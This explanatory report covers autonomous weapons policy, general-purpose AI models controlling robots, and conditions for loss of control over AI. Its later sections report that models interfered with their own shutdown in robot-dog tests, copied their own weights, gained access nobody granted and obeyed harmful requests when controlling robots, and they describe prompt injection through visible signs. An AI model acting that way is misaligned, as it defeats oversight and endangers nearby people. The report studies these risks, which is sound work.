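A manufacturer that tests its classifier on equal numbers of tanks and tractors could accurately report that 99% of its target calls were right. In a farming district with 100 tractors for each tank, about half of the same classifier's target calls would be wrong. For 95% of its target calls to be right where 1 object in 100 is a valid target, the classifier could mistake only about one non-target in 1,900 for a target.

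A commander can also improve the result by choosing where to use the weapon. The base rate of legitimate targets is far higher on an evacuated front line than in a town, so approving a weapon without specifying the area leaves out the base rate, which is the more important number.

An independent check also helps prevent wrong strikes. Suppose a system proposes 99 correct strikes and 99 wrong ones. A reviewer who catches 99% of the wrong calls and accepts 99% of the right ones would leave about 98 correct strikes and one wrong one, while a reviewer who approves everything would leave all 99 wrong strikes. A second AI model trained on similar pictures would be a weaker check, since a civilian lorry that resembles a military one may fool both models. An enemy can also use decoys to cause errors.

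The calculation assumes that someone can identify valid targets by their appearance. Under international humanitarian law, attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. A classifier may recognise a military truck perfectly without detecting that the soldiers in it are surrendering, or that a school next to it is full.

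### US Directive 3000.09

The main US policy is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the department decides what is appropriate for each weapon. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every strike.

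Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions and design it to finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. A weapon that cannot do so should stop or ask the operator. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field. Some supervised systems that defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden attacks are exempt from that review, as long as they do not select people as targets. The deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

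The 2023 version of the directive was still current in February 2026, when OpenAI's agreement to supply the department with AI cited it. But the directive is internal policy, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. The reviews are also largely secret, so outsiders can seldom tell whether a particular weapon passed one or received a waiver.

### Anthropic and the defence department

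A supplier can also set limits by contract, and such limits were the subject of a lawsuit in 2026. The department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's AI model Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy. That September it insisted on using the model for "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

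Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the later dates from the court's opinion. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept the broader terms by 27 February. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth determined that Claude presented a significant supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

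Anthropic's stated reason was that AI is not yet reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons. The courts have not ruled on that question, and they have so far divided over the designations:

- In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a designation under one law, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views.
- On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under a second law by two votes to one. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations.

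The September ruling lets the department remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but it does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government (Broadband Breakfast, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government urged the full court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later the request still appeared to be undecided, and Morse thought the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

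The case shows that a supplier's restriction can be a weak safeguard, because it binds only that supplier's model and a customer that dislikes it can buy another. The department's objection also has some merit, since commanders need to know in advance what a system will refuse to do. Clear written limits and testing would address that concern better than restrictions that users discover during an operation.

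### The UN talks

No treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons, although the general laws of war apply to them. The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. In their joint appeal *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots asked governments to use those elements to negotiate a binding protocol within a year.

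The conference ended on 21 November with a weaker result. Countries gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", and that most countries favoured binding rules but the United States and Russia opposed them. Decisions require consensus, so any one of the convention's 128 parties can block an agreement (Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026)).

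A month earlier, 163 states had supported a UN General Assembly committee resolution that called for negotiating an instrument. They could pursue a treaty outside the convention, as other governments did for landmines in 1997, but it would not bind countries that refused to join. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Under that proposal, a gun that shoots down missiles could remain legal.

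### Would they reduce civilian harm?

Supporters of autonomous weapons start from the poor record of human decisions in war. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after people had watched the target for hours and approved the attack. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines could do better because they don't act from fear or revenge, and can hold fire even when doing so risks their own destruction. He cites a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. This is good evidence that people commit abuses, but it does not show that a machine would recognise non-combatants.

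Developers also claim that self-targeting drones can be more precise than a remote pilot under battlefield conditions, though International Business Times reports the claim without data. The argument is more convincing for terminal guidance, because a jammed drone that still hits the vehicle its operator marked is probably less dangerous to bystanders than one that crashes at random. Air defences that intercept rockets over cities can also save civilians, and that benefit remains despite the Patriot shootings.

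Opponents argue that a weapon that searches for its own targets may kill unlawfully, reproduce biases in its training data, and leave no person clearly accountable. The UN human rights office adds that armed groups and criminals could obtain such weapons. That seems plausible, since the computers in the Russian drones cost a few hundred dollars and are sold for general use. The evidence that these weapons misidentify people more often than soldiers do is much weaker, consisting mainly of base-rate reasoning, failures of older systems such as Patriot, and disputed incidents such as those in Libya.

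A comparison of civilians harmed per attack by autonomous and human-directed weapons in similar places would settle the matter, but neither side has one. An army could produce this comparison from its strike logs if they recorded the area, the object the AI selected, what that object turned out to be, and any attack a person cancelled. Outside investigators would then need access to some of the strike sites.

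Autonomous weapons might cause fewer civilian casualties per attack without reducing the total. If they halved the casualties per attack but were cheap enough for an army to make three times as many attacks, total civilian casualties would rise by half.

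## Assessing general-purpose AI models that operate machines

Waymo's driving software, Patriot's classification rules and the valve controller at Yokkaichi each do one job, whereas *general-purpose models*, such as the large language models behind chatbots, do many. Anyone with suitable software can connect one of these models to a machine.

An assessor therefore learns what the AI may command mainly from how the model is connected to the machine, and a description of the model helps little. For example, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, gave nine models control of a two-armed robot through three actions: move the arms to stated positions, declare the task done, or give up. That list is shorter than the cooling program's list of twelve, but a chilled-water setpoint means the same thing every day, whereas the same permitted arm movement can put a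 glass on a shelf or push it off, depending on where the glass is.

A narrow controller has an operating domain that somebody defined and tested, but people can ask a robot run by a language model for anything in ordinary words, including tasks that nobody has tried on that robot. One model may also run robot arms, wheeled robots and laboratory equipment from different manufacturers, so a single flaw in it could affect machines belonging to unrelated owners.

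### Three designs

| Design | What the model produces | What moves the machine | Where errors enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | A route, a goal or the next step | Ordinary navigation or control software | The plan is wrong, or assumes something the machine cannot do |
| Movement model | Positions for an arm and its gripper, or joint movements | Motor controllers | The model misjudges distance, grip or timing |
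| Code writer | A control program | The program, often with the model no longer involved | A bug or wrong assumption repeats until something stops it |

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a movement model trained on robot data to turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Researchers have also tested ordinary language models in this role without training them on robot data.

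Many robots combine more than one type of model. For example, *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 as a language model that plans and a vision-language-action model (VLA) that carries out each step. This combination adds a source of error, because the planner may plan a step that the VLA cannot perform, or may fail to detect that a step went wrong.

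Language models are slow by the standards of control engineering. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic's red team, reports that balancing a legged robot would take about 83 decisions a second, while the models made one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. A robot moving at 1 m/s travels 2.5 to 5 m in that time, so it needs a way to stop for people that doesn't depend on the model's response. Berman and colleagues paused their simulator while the models worked, so the scores for direct control of legged robots are upper limits on how well the models would perform in real time.

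They also found that how a model was connected to the arm mattered as much as which model it was. When models moved a simulated arm themselves, they completed between 0 and 5.5% of tasks. One model's success on ten of the tasks rose from 6% to 32% when it was given a simple tool that named the object at a chosen point in the picture and gave its distance. Success was much higher when models supervised a vision-language-action model (VLA), but on the standard tasks every model did worse than the VLA alone, partly because some models overrode its good suggestions. On three new tasks that the VLA failed, supervision by the strongest models improved results somewhat. A safety finding therefore applies to one model with one set of tools, and adding a tool calls for a new assessment.

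### Two drives on Mars

The best-documented use of a planner was on Mars, where there was nobody to hurt. On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 m and 246 m along routes planned by Anthropic's model Claude. According to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the model used orbital photographs and data on the slope of the ground to identify boulders, sand ripples and other features. It then produced a line of *waypoints*, the fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions.

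Claude wrote the commands in the rover's own programming language, joining ten-metre segments and then revising its route, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. Three safeguards stood between a bad plan and a stranded rover:

- Engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables, including its predicted positions.
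- Rover drivers reviewed the plans and made small changes. Ground-level pictures, which Claude had not received, gave them a clearer view of sand ripples beside a narrow corridor, and they divided the route more finely there.
- The rover's existing navigation system could steer around obstacles between waypoints.

NASA JPL describes the route as made "without the input of human route planners", which is hard to reconcile with the drivers' changes. The changes were minor, but they show the value of a check that uses different information from the AI's, because a simulation built only on the orbital data could have missed the same things the model did.

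This was human-in-the-loop control with enough time for a real review. Once the rover set off, nobody could have intervened in time, because a signal takes about 20 minutes to arrive. The stakes for the mission were high, since sand permanently trapped an earlier rover, Spirit, in 2009.

Two successes give little information about the failure rate. Even if 78% of such drives failed, there would be about a 5% chance that both would succeed. The drives also tested Claude's plans after people had corrected them. To judge Claude's own contribution, NASA would need to count the corrections over many plans and compare that count with the number that human planners' first drafts need. Anthropic reports that the engineers expect to halve their planning time, but this is an estimate, not a measurement.

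### A robot dog and a program written by Claude

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested the code-writing design on robot dogs. In August 2025, eight Anthropic employees with little robotics experience split into two teams and spent a day trying to make the robots fetch beach balls. The team that could use Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. With only two teams, a difference in talent or luck could explain some of the gap.

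The team with Claude also caused the day's near-accident. The team told its robot to walk at 1 m/s for five seconds, but the other team's table was less than 5 m away. The organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off before it hit anything. Anthropic attributes this to a person's arithmetic error, but a model could make the same mistake. A separate program that stopped the robot whenever its sensors detected something close ahead would have guarded against the error whether a person or a model made it.

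In a follow-up to *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, a laptop connected to the robot and ran three trials. A researcher typed the first instruction, approved commands and told the model when to move to the next task. Both human teams had completed four tasks, which involved work such as connecting to the robot's sensors and writing its control software. The model averaged under 10 minutes on these, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without it. The robot still failed to fetch the ball, as it had with the human teams' programs, because it hit the ball with too little control.

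Ilie and colleagues work for the company that makes the model, and they do not report whether the researcher refused any commands. Even so, a gap of this size is unlikely to be luck. It suggests that connecting to an unfamiliar robot, which used to take specialist skill or hours of frustrating work, no longer limits who can use a language model to control one. That helps small laboratories, but it also removes an obstacle for careless or malicious users.

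### Letting the model choose every movement

Tests from September and October 2026 have superseded the low scores for direct control that Berman and colleagues reported in July. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra choose every movement of a simulated two-armed robot. Astra succeeded in 22.5% of trials (472 of 2,100, across 42 tasks), beating all 40 specialised robot models on the public ranking, the best of which managed 19.3%. But Astra had an advantage, because it received written descriptions of the tasks and their scoring, and the researchers did not rerun the specialised models with that text.

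Astra's results varied widely between tasks. It succeeded 60% of the time at arranging digits into the largest number, a task on which no specialised model exceeded 5%. It never succeeded at inserting tubes into a rack, which one specialised model did 59% of the time. Two other language models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-Flash, succeeded in less than 2% of trials overall.

Zhang and colleagues ended their tests on real hardware early because Astra repeatedly commanded unsafe or physically unreasonable movements, some of which damaged equipment. Nobody was hurt. Their software rejected impossible positions, but they say it did not guarantee collision-free movements.

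Leet and colleagues completed a larger test on real arms. Two programs outside the model checked each command. One kept the arms within their operating limits, and the other capped how far an arm could move in one action. Neither could detect a hand in the way. Each of fifteen configurations of the nine models attempted each of six tasks 20 times, with at most 40 actions per attempt. The tasks included stacking bowls and putting a cap on a pen.

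Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best average score, 48.4%, barely ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The score gives credit for partial progress, and the models fully completed tasks much less often. When the stronger models did badly, it was usually because of a mistake they could not undo, such as knocking an object off the table or squeezing a pen lid so that it shot out of reach. GPT-6 Astra, one of the models tested, graded the recordings, so it would be worth having people check a sample of the grades.

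The best scores in this test doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026. One more doubling from 48.4% would bring the score to 97% by the end of the year. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so the trend cannot serve as a forecast for much longer. The limit of 40 actions held the scores down. Leet and colleagues cite another study, by Jia and colleagues, in which Astra used the same type of arm and could also write programs. It succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight task set-ups, although attempts took tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars.

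*Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models follow instructions and how well they manipulate objects as separate skills, in simulation. On a scale from 0 to 1, four current models scored 0.86 to 0.99 for following instructions but only 0.39 to 0.47 for general manipulation. The specialised robot models in the comparison scored 0.63 to 0.66 for manipulation. A robot that clearly understands a request may therefore still drop what it picks up, which is easy to forget when watching one respond to speech.

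### Household errands and the safety of instructions

*Butter-Bench*, by the company Andon Labs, tests only the planner. Its robot is a wheeled base with a camera, a laser scanner and standard navigation software, so it needs no VLA. The tasks are steps in delivering butter to someone in a building. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of its runs, while people operating the same robot through a web page completed 95%.

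Those scores are for models from October 2025. Their developers have since released much stronger ones, so 40% is not a fair estimate of what a planner can do now. The samples were also small, as each model attempted each of the six tasks only five times. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, Google's version of Gemini for robots, completed 27% of its runs. Sharrock and colleagues conclude that the additional training for robots did not help, but the model completed only four fewer runs out of 30 than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

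The kinds of failure are more useful to an assessor than the scores. None of the models detected that a person had moved from the place marked on the map. They waited for the person to confirm taking the butter in only 10% of runs, compared with 67% for the human operators. Leaving too early is harmless when the robot is carrying butter, but a robot that drives off while a worker is still lifting a heavy load from it could injure someone.

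During testing, a model also tried to take the wheeled robot down stairs. After the researchers told it that the robot had wheels, it began to avoid stairs, but it often couldn't distinguish them from ramps. At least once it moved closer to photograph some stairs as a warning and drove off the edge. No list of instructions can cover every physical fact of this kind, but a downward-facing sensor that cuts power to the wheels at a drop would work even if the model misjudged the floor.

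Google DeepMind's safety benchmark for robots, ASIMOV, tests whether a model recognises that an action would be dangerous. Some of its scenarios are based on hospital injury records. A model that cannot recognise danger in a description is unfit to run a robot near people. A high score is weaker evidence of safety, because the models in *Butter-Bench* could warn about stairs and still let the robot fall down them.

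### Laboratories run by robots

In an automated laboratory, a model can choose an experiment, have robots carry it out, read the results and choose the next one. The robots' movements are mostly fixed routines, so the main risk comes from the model's choice of substances, quantities and temperatures. Berman and colleagues think a language model could plausibly control a stationary arm for laboratory work already, since the arm doesn't have to keep its balance.

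*Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic released a research preview of its Model Hardware Standard, a framework for connecting AI to scientific and factory equipment, in August 2026. A common standard would make it easier to connect a model to many instruments and to enforce limits in one place. The release of a preview does not show how many laboratories use the standard or how safely they use it.

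The limits need to apply to whole experiments, because two approved chemicals can react violently at a temperature the heater is permitted to reach. Having a chemist approve every plan soon becomes impractical. At 500 experiments a day and two minutes each, the checking would take nearly 17 hours. A laboratory could do what a chemical plant does and have people review only the plans that fall outside an approved range. It would then have to track the number of these plans, since a rise would make those reviews hasty too.

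### What can go wrong

**Misreading a scene** is the best-supported risk, because researchers have seen it happen on real robots. In tests by Berman and colleagues, one model detected its target's reflection in a glass door and made a robot dog charge at the door until somebody stopped it. Another model treated a bin directly ahead as out of the way, and the robot caught a leg in the bin and dragged the bin for a couple of metres.

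Poor images make such errors more likely, more so for some models than others. When Huang and colleagues added blocked lenses, lost frames and image noise, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol lost 0.77 points on a 0-to-1 scale for following instructions, while Claude Opus 5.5 lost 0.20. The two models scored almost the same with clean images, so testing only with those would have missed the difference.

The model's explanation of the bin was confident but wrong, so discarding actions in which a model has low confidence, as Google's cooling system does, would not have helped. Checking the result of each action helps more. In the bowl-stacking task, the robot's sensor gave the same reading whether the gripper held the thin rim of a bowl or nothing. The stronger models tested their grip by lifting, while weaker ones often let go of bowls they already held. Testing a grip this way is suitable only when a failed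 attempt does no harm, as with a plastic bowl but not a pan of hot oil.

**Instructions hidden in what the robot sees.** A language model reads text in a camera image as well as text from its user, and may treat both as instructions. A sign, a label or a screen in the room could therefore redirect a robot that nobody has hacked. The more public the space, the more people could put such text there. The mechanism is known, but the sources above give no rate for working robots, so its frequency should be treated as unknown. A simple test is to put irrelevant or contradictory notices in view and record whether the robot's behaviour changes.

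**Misuse.** Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* describes tests in which researchers got a range of AI-controlled robots to take hazardous actions by prompting them. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) reports that language models controlling a robot comply with requests they refuse in conversation. A model's good conduct as a chatbot is therefore poor evidence of how it will behave when it controls a robot. These findings don't show how often people attempt such misuse, which depends on who can give the robot instructions.

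Models still control robot arms clumsily, which limits what a misused arm can do for now, but they are improving too quickly for this to be a good long-term safeguard. Leet and colleagues say one reason to track these skills is the risk that models could help malicious users produce dangerous chemical or biological agents. Controls on who may instruct the machine, and on which materials it can reach, work even if the model complies with a harmful request.

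**Interference with shutdown.** In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a model controlling a robot dog sometimes acted to prevent its own shutdown. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it in simulated trials. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined Palisade's earlier software-only test and attributed the behaviour to unclear instructions about which goal came first. In that test, the behaviour stopped once the instructions gave shutdown priority.

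The two results differ on how well clear instructions work, but both imply that a stop button should not rely on the model at any step, even on a walking robot that has to stay powered to avoid falling.

### How to judge a trial

What a trial can show depends mostly on how many attempts it included, what people did during them, which limits outside the model stayed in place, and how much the setting varied.

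| Trial | Attempts | What people did | Limits outside the model | Variety of settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars drives | 2 | Reviewed and adjusted the plans | Simulation and the rover's obstacle avoidance | One area of one crater |
| Second Project Fetch | 3 | Approved commands and each new task | Approval by the researcher | One type of robot |
| Leet and colleagues | 120 per configuration | Set up each scene | Arm limits and a cap on each movement | Six tasks on one type of robot |
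| *Butter-Bench* | 30 per model | Answered questions and messages | Standard navigation software | One building |

The number of attempts matters because a few runs give only a rough estimate of a system's success rate. Two successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 5% to 85%. A video of one success is compatible with nearly any rate, since the maker may have recorded 50 attempts and published the best.

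The table's third column is often the hardest to fill in from a published account. If an engineer stood by with a stop button, a useful record would include every press and what would probably have happened without it. The near-accident in Anthropic's warehouse was the most informative event of the day for safety, but it would not appear in a table of completed tasks.

Success scores can also hide harm. Leet and colleagues credit each attempt with the furthest stage the robot reached, even if it then undid its work. That is reasonable for measuring skill, but a robot could earn most of the marks and then sweep everything onto the floor. A safety trial should count collisions, dropped objects and excessive force separately, even in successful attempts.

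A model's results in one setting can carry over very poorly to another. In Leet and colleagues' tests on real robot arms, Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Argon each stacked the bowls in at least 70% of attempts. In Huang and colleagues' simulation, all four scored zero on a bowl-stacking task, mainly because they ran out of steps while trying to grip the rims. The two studies used different arms, bowls and control software, and a different reasoning setting for Argon. It is therefore safer to repeat the trial at the site of a planned deployment, changing the lighting, the objects, the wording of requests and the position of people one at a time.

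### Demonstrations and paid daily use

None of the trials in the table was a service that a paying customer relied on every day. NASA called its drives a demonstration, and the other three were experiments. The Digit humanoids in a Georgia warehouse do paid work, but the number of containers they have moved doesn't show how much of their movement a general-purpose model chose. A supplier who cites commercial use should be able to say which decisions the model makes, how many hours a week it makes them, and how often staff step in.

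Cost and speed give some idea of how close these models are to routine work. In Leet and colleagues' tests, Astra's fastest setting completed about 54 small steps an hour at $4.51 each, or roughly $245 an hour. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cost about $5.50 an hour but took more than four minutes per step. Argon, the highest scorer, was slower still, and during its long pauses an arm sometimes held a strained position until the arm overheated and the trial had to end. This fault could occur many times in a full working day, but a short demonstration would probably miss it.

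## Comparing present systems with loss of control

Nearly every machine in the earlier cases has someone who can switch it off, repair it or stop charging it. Loss of control is the hypothesised situation in which those measures would no longer be enough to keep a system under control. To compare present systems with that situation, an assessor has to split it into conditions that a system either meets or doesn't.

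In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) name three factors. An AI system would need capabilities that could undermine human control, a tendency to use them in that way, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, started from outcomes instead. For *The Loss of Control Playbook*, its researchers reviewed 130 works and extracted 12 concrete scenarios. They compared these by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun), and arrived at three degrees:

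- A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience, but less than the US government's threshold for a national-level event.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult, though not impossible, to contain.
- *Strict loss of control* ends in human extinction.

On this scale, the robotaxi faults that led to recalls would be deviations at most.

### Five conditions

Loss of control through machines would require more than loss of control on computers alone. The first requirement is that the system can carry a plan through many different tasks and recover when a step fails. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that agents could not yet operate on their own for long enough, because they failed on longer tasks and lost track of their progress. Some of the experts they cite think AI will never develop the necessary abilities, while others consider human extinction plausible.

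The February judgement may soon be out of date. Bengio and colleagues wrote that the length of task an agent can complete had doubled every seven months on average since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering since late 2024, or about sevenfold growth a year.

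The second condition is command over many kinds of machine. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) at RAND, a US research institute, make the fullest case for its importance in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*. They worry about robots that combine mobility, dexterous hands and enough onboard computing power to run artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. They consider a hijacked humanoid far more dangerous than a hijacked vacuum cleaner, because an attacker could do more with a more capable robot.

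They also point out that the world's robots, drones and autonomous vehicles greatly outnumber US federal staff. That comparison is weak because it doesn't show how many machines one attacker could command. Bengio and colleagues put more weight on how critical the connected system is. In their view, access to one power grid could matter more than access to a million vacuum cleaners.

The third is the ability to gain permissions. Apollo's researchers distinguish *affordances*, the actions that a system's tools and connections make possible, from *permissions*, the actions it has authority to take. They say a system may acquire too many of both because people grant them for convenience or profit, or because it exploits weaknesses to expand its own access. If people grant enough of them, the system needs no skill at gaining permissions. Vermeer and colleagues are less worried about most settings,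 where they think existing security practice could control the risks if people applied it properly.

The fourth is resistance to being stopped. Bengio and colleagues list several abilities that would help a system resist, including evading monitoring and copying itself to other computers. The sceptics they cite expect monitoring to catch such behaviour in time. In one laboratory study, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights to new servers, but models in other tests could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to obtain cloud computing. Palisade and Google DeepMind reached different results on whether clear instructions stop a model from interfering with shutdown.

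The fifth condition, that robots can get power, repairs and parts without human help, has received much less attention. Vermeer and colleagues come closest to discussing it when they warn that skilled repair workers could be scarce after an attack if robots had already taken over their jobs. But their warning is about people's dependence on robots and doesn't address whether robots could keep running without people.

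A simple model shows how much that dependence limits a fleet. If each machine needs human help on average once every *h* hours, at random times, the share still working after *t* hours without any help is

share still working = e^(−t/h)

Suppose each of 3,000 vehicles needs a person once a day on average, at random times, to charge it, clean a sensor or free it from a kerb. After three days without help, about 150 would still be running. The computers that run the AI also need electricity, cooling and spare parts.

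This limits how long a loss of control could last more than the initial damage it could do. Vermeer and colleagues imagine hijacked vehicles and drones attacking the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, which handle about a third of US container shipping. The attackers would not need to repair anything, because the damage could be complete within hours. Such an attack could be a bounded loss of control without meeting the fifth condition, but a permanent loss of control through machines would have to meet it.

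### How far the conditions depend on each other

All five conditions have to hold, but they are probably not independent. A model that became much better at planning would probably also become better at operating unfamiliar machines, obtaining permissions and avoiding a stop. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each condition had an even chance of being met by some date. If they were independent, the chance of all five being met would be about 3% (0.5⁵). If those four were met together and the fifth remained independent, the chance would be 25%.

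The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that even a 5% probability of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority. The invented figures fall above or below 5% depending only on how closely the conditions are linked. Nobody has measured these probabilities or the links between them, so precise estimates of the overall risk deserve little trust.

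### Five deployments compared

In the table, 0 means a system does not meet the condition, 1 means it meets the condition partly or only in tests, and 2 means it meets the condition in ordinary use. The scores are judgements based on the cases above and the security tests below.

| Deployment | Planning across many tasks | Many kinds of machine | Gaining permissions | Resisting a stop | Power, repair and parts |
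|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant controller | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Robotaxi fleet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factory humanoid | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack drone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| General-purpose model with tools | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The plant controller at Yokkaichi adjusts two valves to keep one liquid level steady, which explains its first two zeros. Rules limit the settings it can send, and there is no sign that it can change those rules. Operators can return to conventional control, and people supply the plant's power and maintain its equipment.

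A robotaxi fleet has far more machines, but they are all cars and plan only how to drive. The Waymo cars that entered closed lanes had misjudged the road, which is different from acquiring new authority. Waymo stopped its passenger service on freeways the same day California ordered it to, so the fleet gets 0 for resisting a stop. It also depends on people for electricity, cleaning, repairs and retrieving stuck cars.

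Factory humanoids get 1 for command over many kinds of machine because a robot with arms and legs could in principle open doors, press switches and use tools made for people. The Digits now at work only move containers, so they get 0 for planning. They don't obtain permissions for themselves. Cutting the power may make one fall, which is a hazard to people nearby but not resistance to being stopped. A humanoid that can connect itself to a charger still relies on people for electricity and replacement joints.

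Once jamming has cut the link to an attack drone, nobody can recall it. A score of 1 seems fairer than the 2 some assessors would give it for that, because the flight soon ends and the drone usually destroys itself. It cannot widen its orders or command other equipment. People choose its mission, charge its battery and build its replacement.

The general-purpose model with tools is the only one of the five systems that scores on most conditions. It can plan many kinds of task, though not yet reliably over long periods. In trials, models have operated robot arms and robot dogs, often clumsily and only after people connected them. Some models have gained access that nobody gave them, and some have interfered with a shutdown in experiments. The model scores zero on power and repair because it runs in data centres that people build, supply and maintain.

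Adding up the scores would be misleading. A high score on planning would not make up for a missing connection to machines, and a system that scored 2 on two conditions could be more dangerous than one that scored 1 on four.

### Narrow systems with no wider aims

One argument holds that narrow systems provide no evidence about loss of control. A program that regulates a liquid level has no aim beyond that level, so it has no reason to deceive anyone or prevent a shutdown. Bengio and colleagues support part of this argument when they distinguish loss of control from AI that merely behaves in ways nobody intended. A robotaxi that misreads traffic cones is an example of unintended behavior.

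The argument is right about motives. The record of the valve controller at Yokkaichi, however good or bad, would not be evidence of whether a future general-purpose model would try to escape oversight.

Narrow systems still provide evidence about how an AI can learn the wrong aim. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a program to collect a coin in a computer game. The coin was always in the same place during training. When the researchers moved it, the program ignored the coin and went to the old place. It had learned to reach a location competently instead of collecting the coin, and it had no aims outside the game.

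Apollo's researchers weaken the argument further, because their account doesn't require the AI to want anything. They describe a *state of vulnerability*, in which at least one highly advanced system has, or could acquire, enough capability, resources and authority for a single trigger to cause bounded or strict loss of control. The trigger could be misaligned behaviour or an ordinary malfunction, and they add that nobody could credibly verify that such a system would never malfunction. That is a good reason to avoid the state of vulnerability, but it doesn't show that the state is near. Present narrow systems are not advanced enough to create it.

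People could also lose control more slowly, by relying on AI too heavily for important functions, without any system taking control from them. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control and distinguish it from the active kind, which is their main subject. Narrow systems could contribute to passive loss of control. If a country's water plants all ran on learned controllers and the operators' manual skills faded, as Bainbridge warned, staff might find the controllers hard to switch off even though no controller resisted.

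Narrow deployments are therefore poor evidence about an AI's tendencies, but they do show how much authority people give to an AI that works well and how hard it is for them to take that authority back.

### Adding the missing part later

The opposite argument is that present limits are no comfort, because somebody could add the missing ability later. Vermeer and colleagues write that capable robots might be "one software update or hack away" from serving an attacker. An update and a hack are different ways this could happen, so they need separate tests.

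An update can quickly change a machine's behaviour, as Waymo's school-bus fault showed, but it cannot change the machine's body, its wiring or any protection outside the software. Even after the worst possible update, the program at Yokkaichi would control only two valves, and the plant's interlocks and alarms would remain in place. A robotaxi would be much more dangerous because its software drives a heavy vehicle at speed among people. It is therefore useful to ask what a given machine could do if its software were hostile.

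Computing power is another limit. Vermeer and colleagues note that a robot that cannot run a large model on board would be less useful to an attacker with AGI. The model could run elsewhere and send commands by radio, but people could then cut the link. Today's language models also take seconds to make each decision. These limits would matter less for slow machines, such as pumps and valves, than for a walking robot.

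Vermeer and colleagues propose several restrictions:

- Robots could accept software updates only while at rest and wired to an authorised charging station.
- They could ignore wireless signals except those from an authorised human controller.
- They could carry receivers that keep them away from sensitive sites or shut them down safely.
- Manufacturers could leave out any sensor, joint or computing power that the job does not require.

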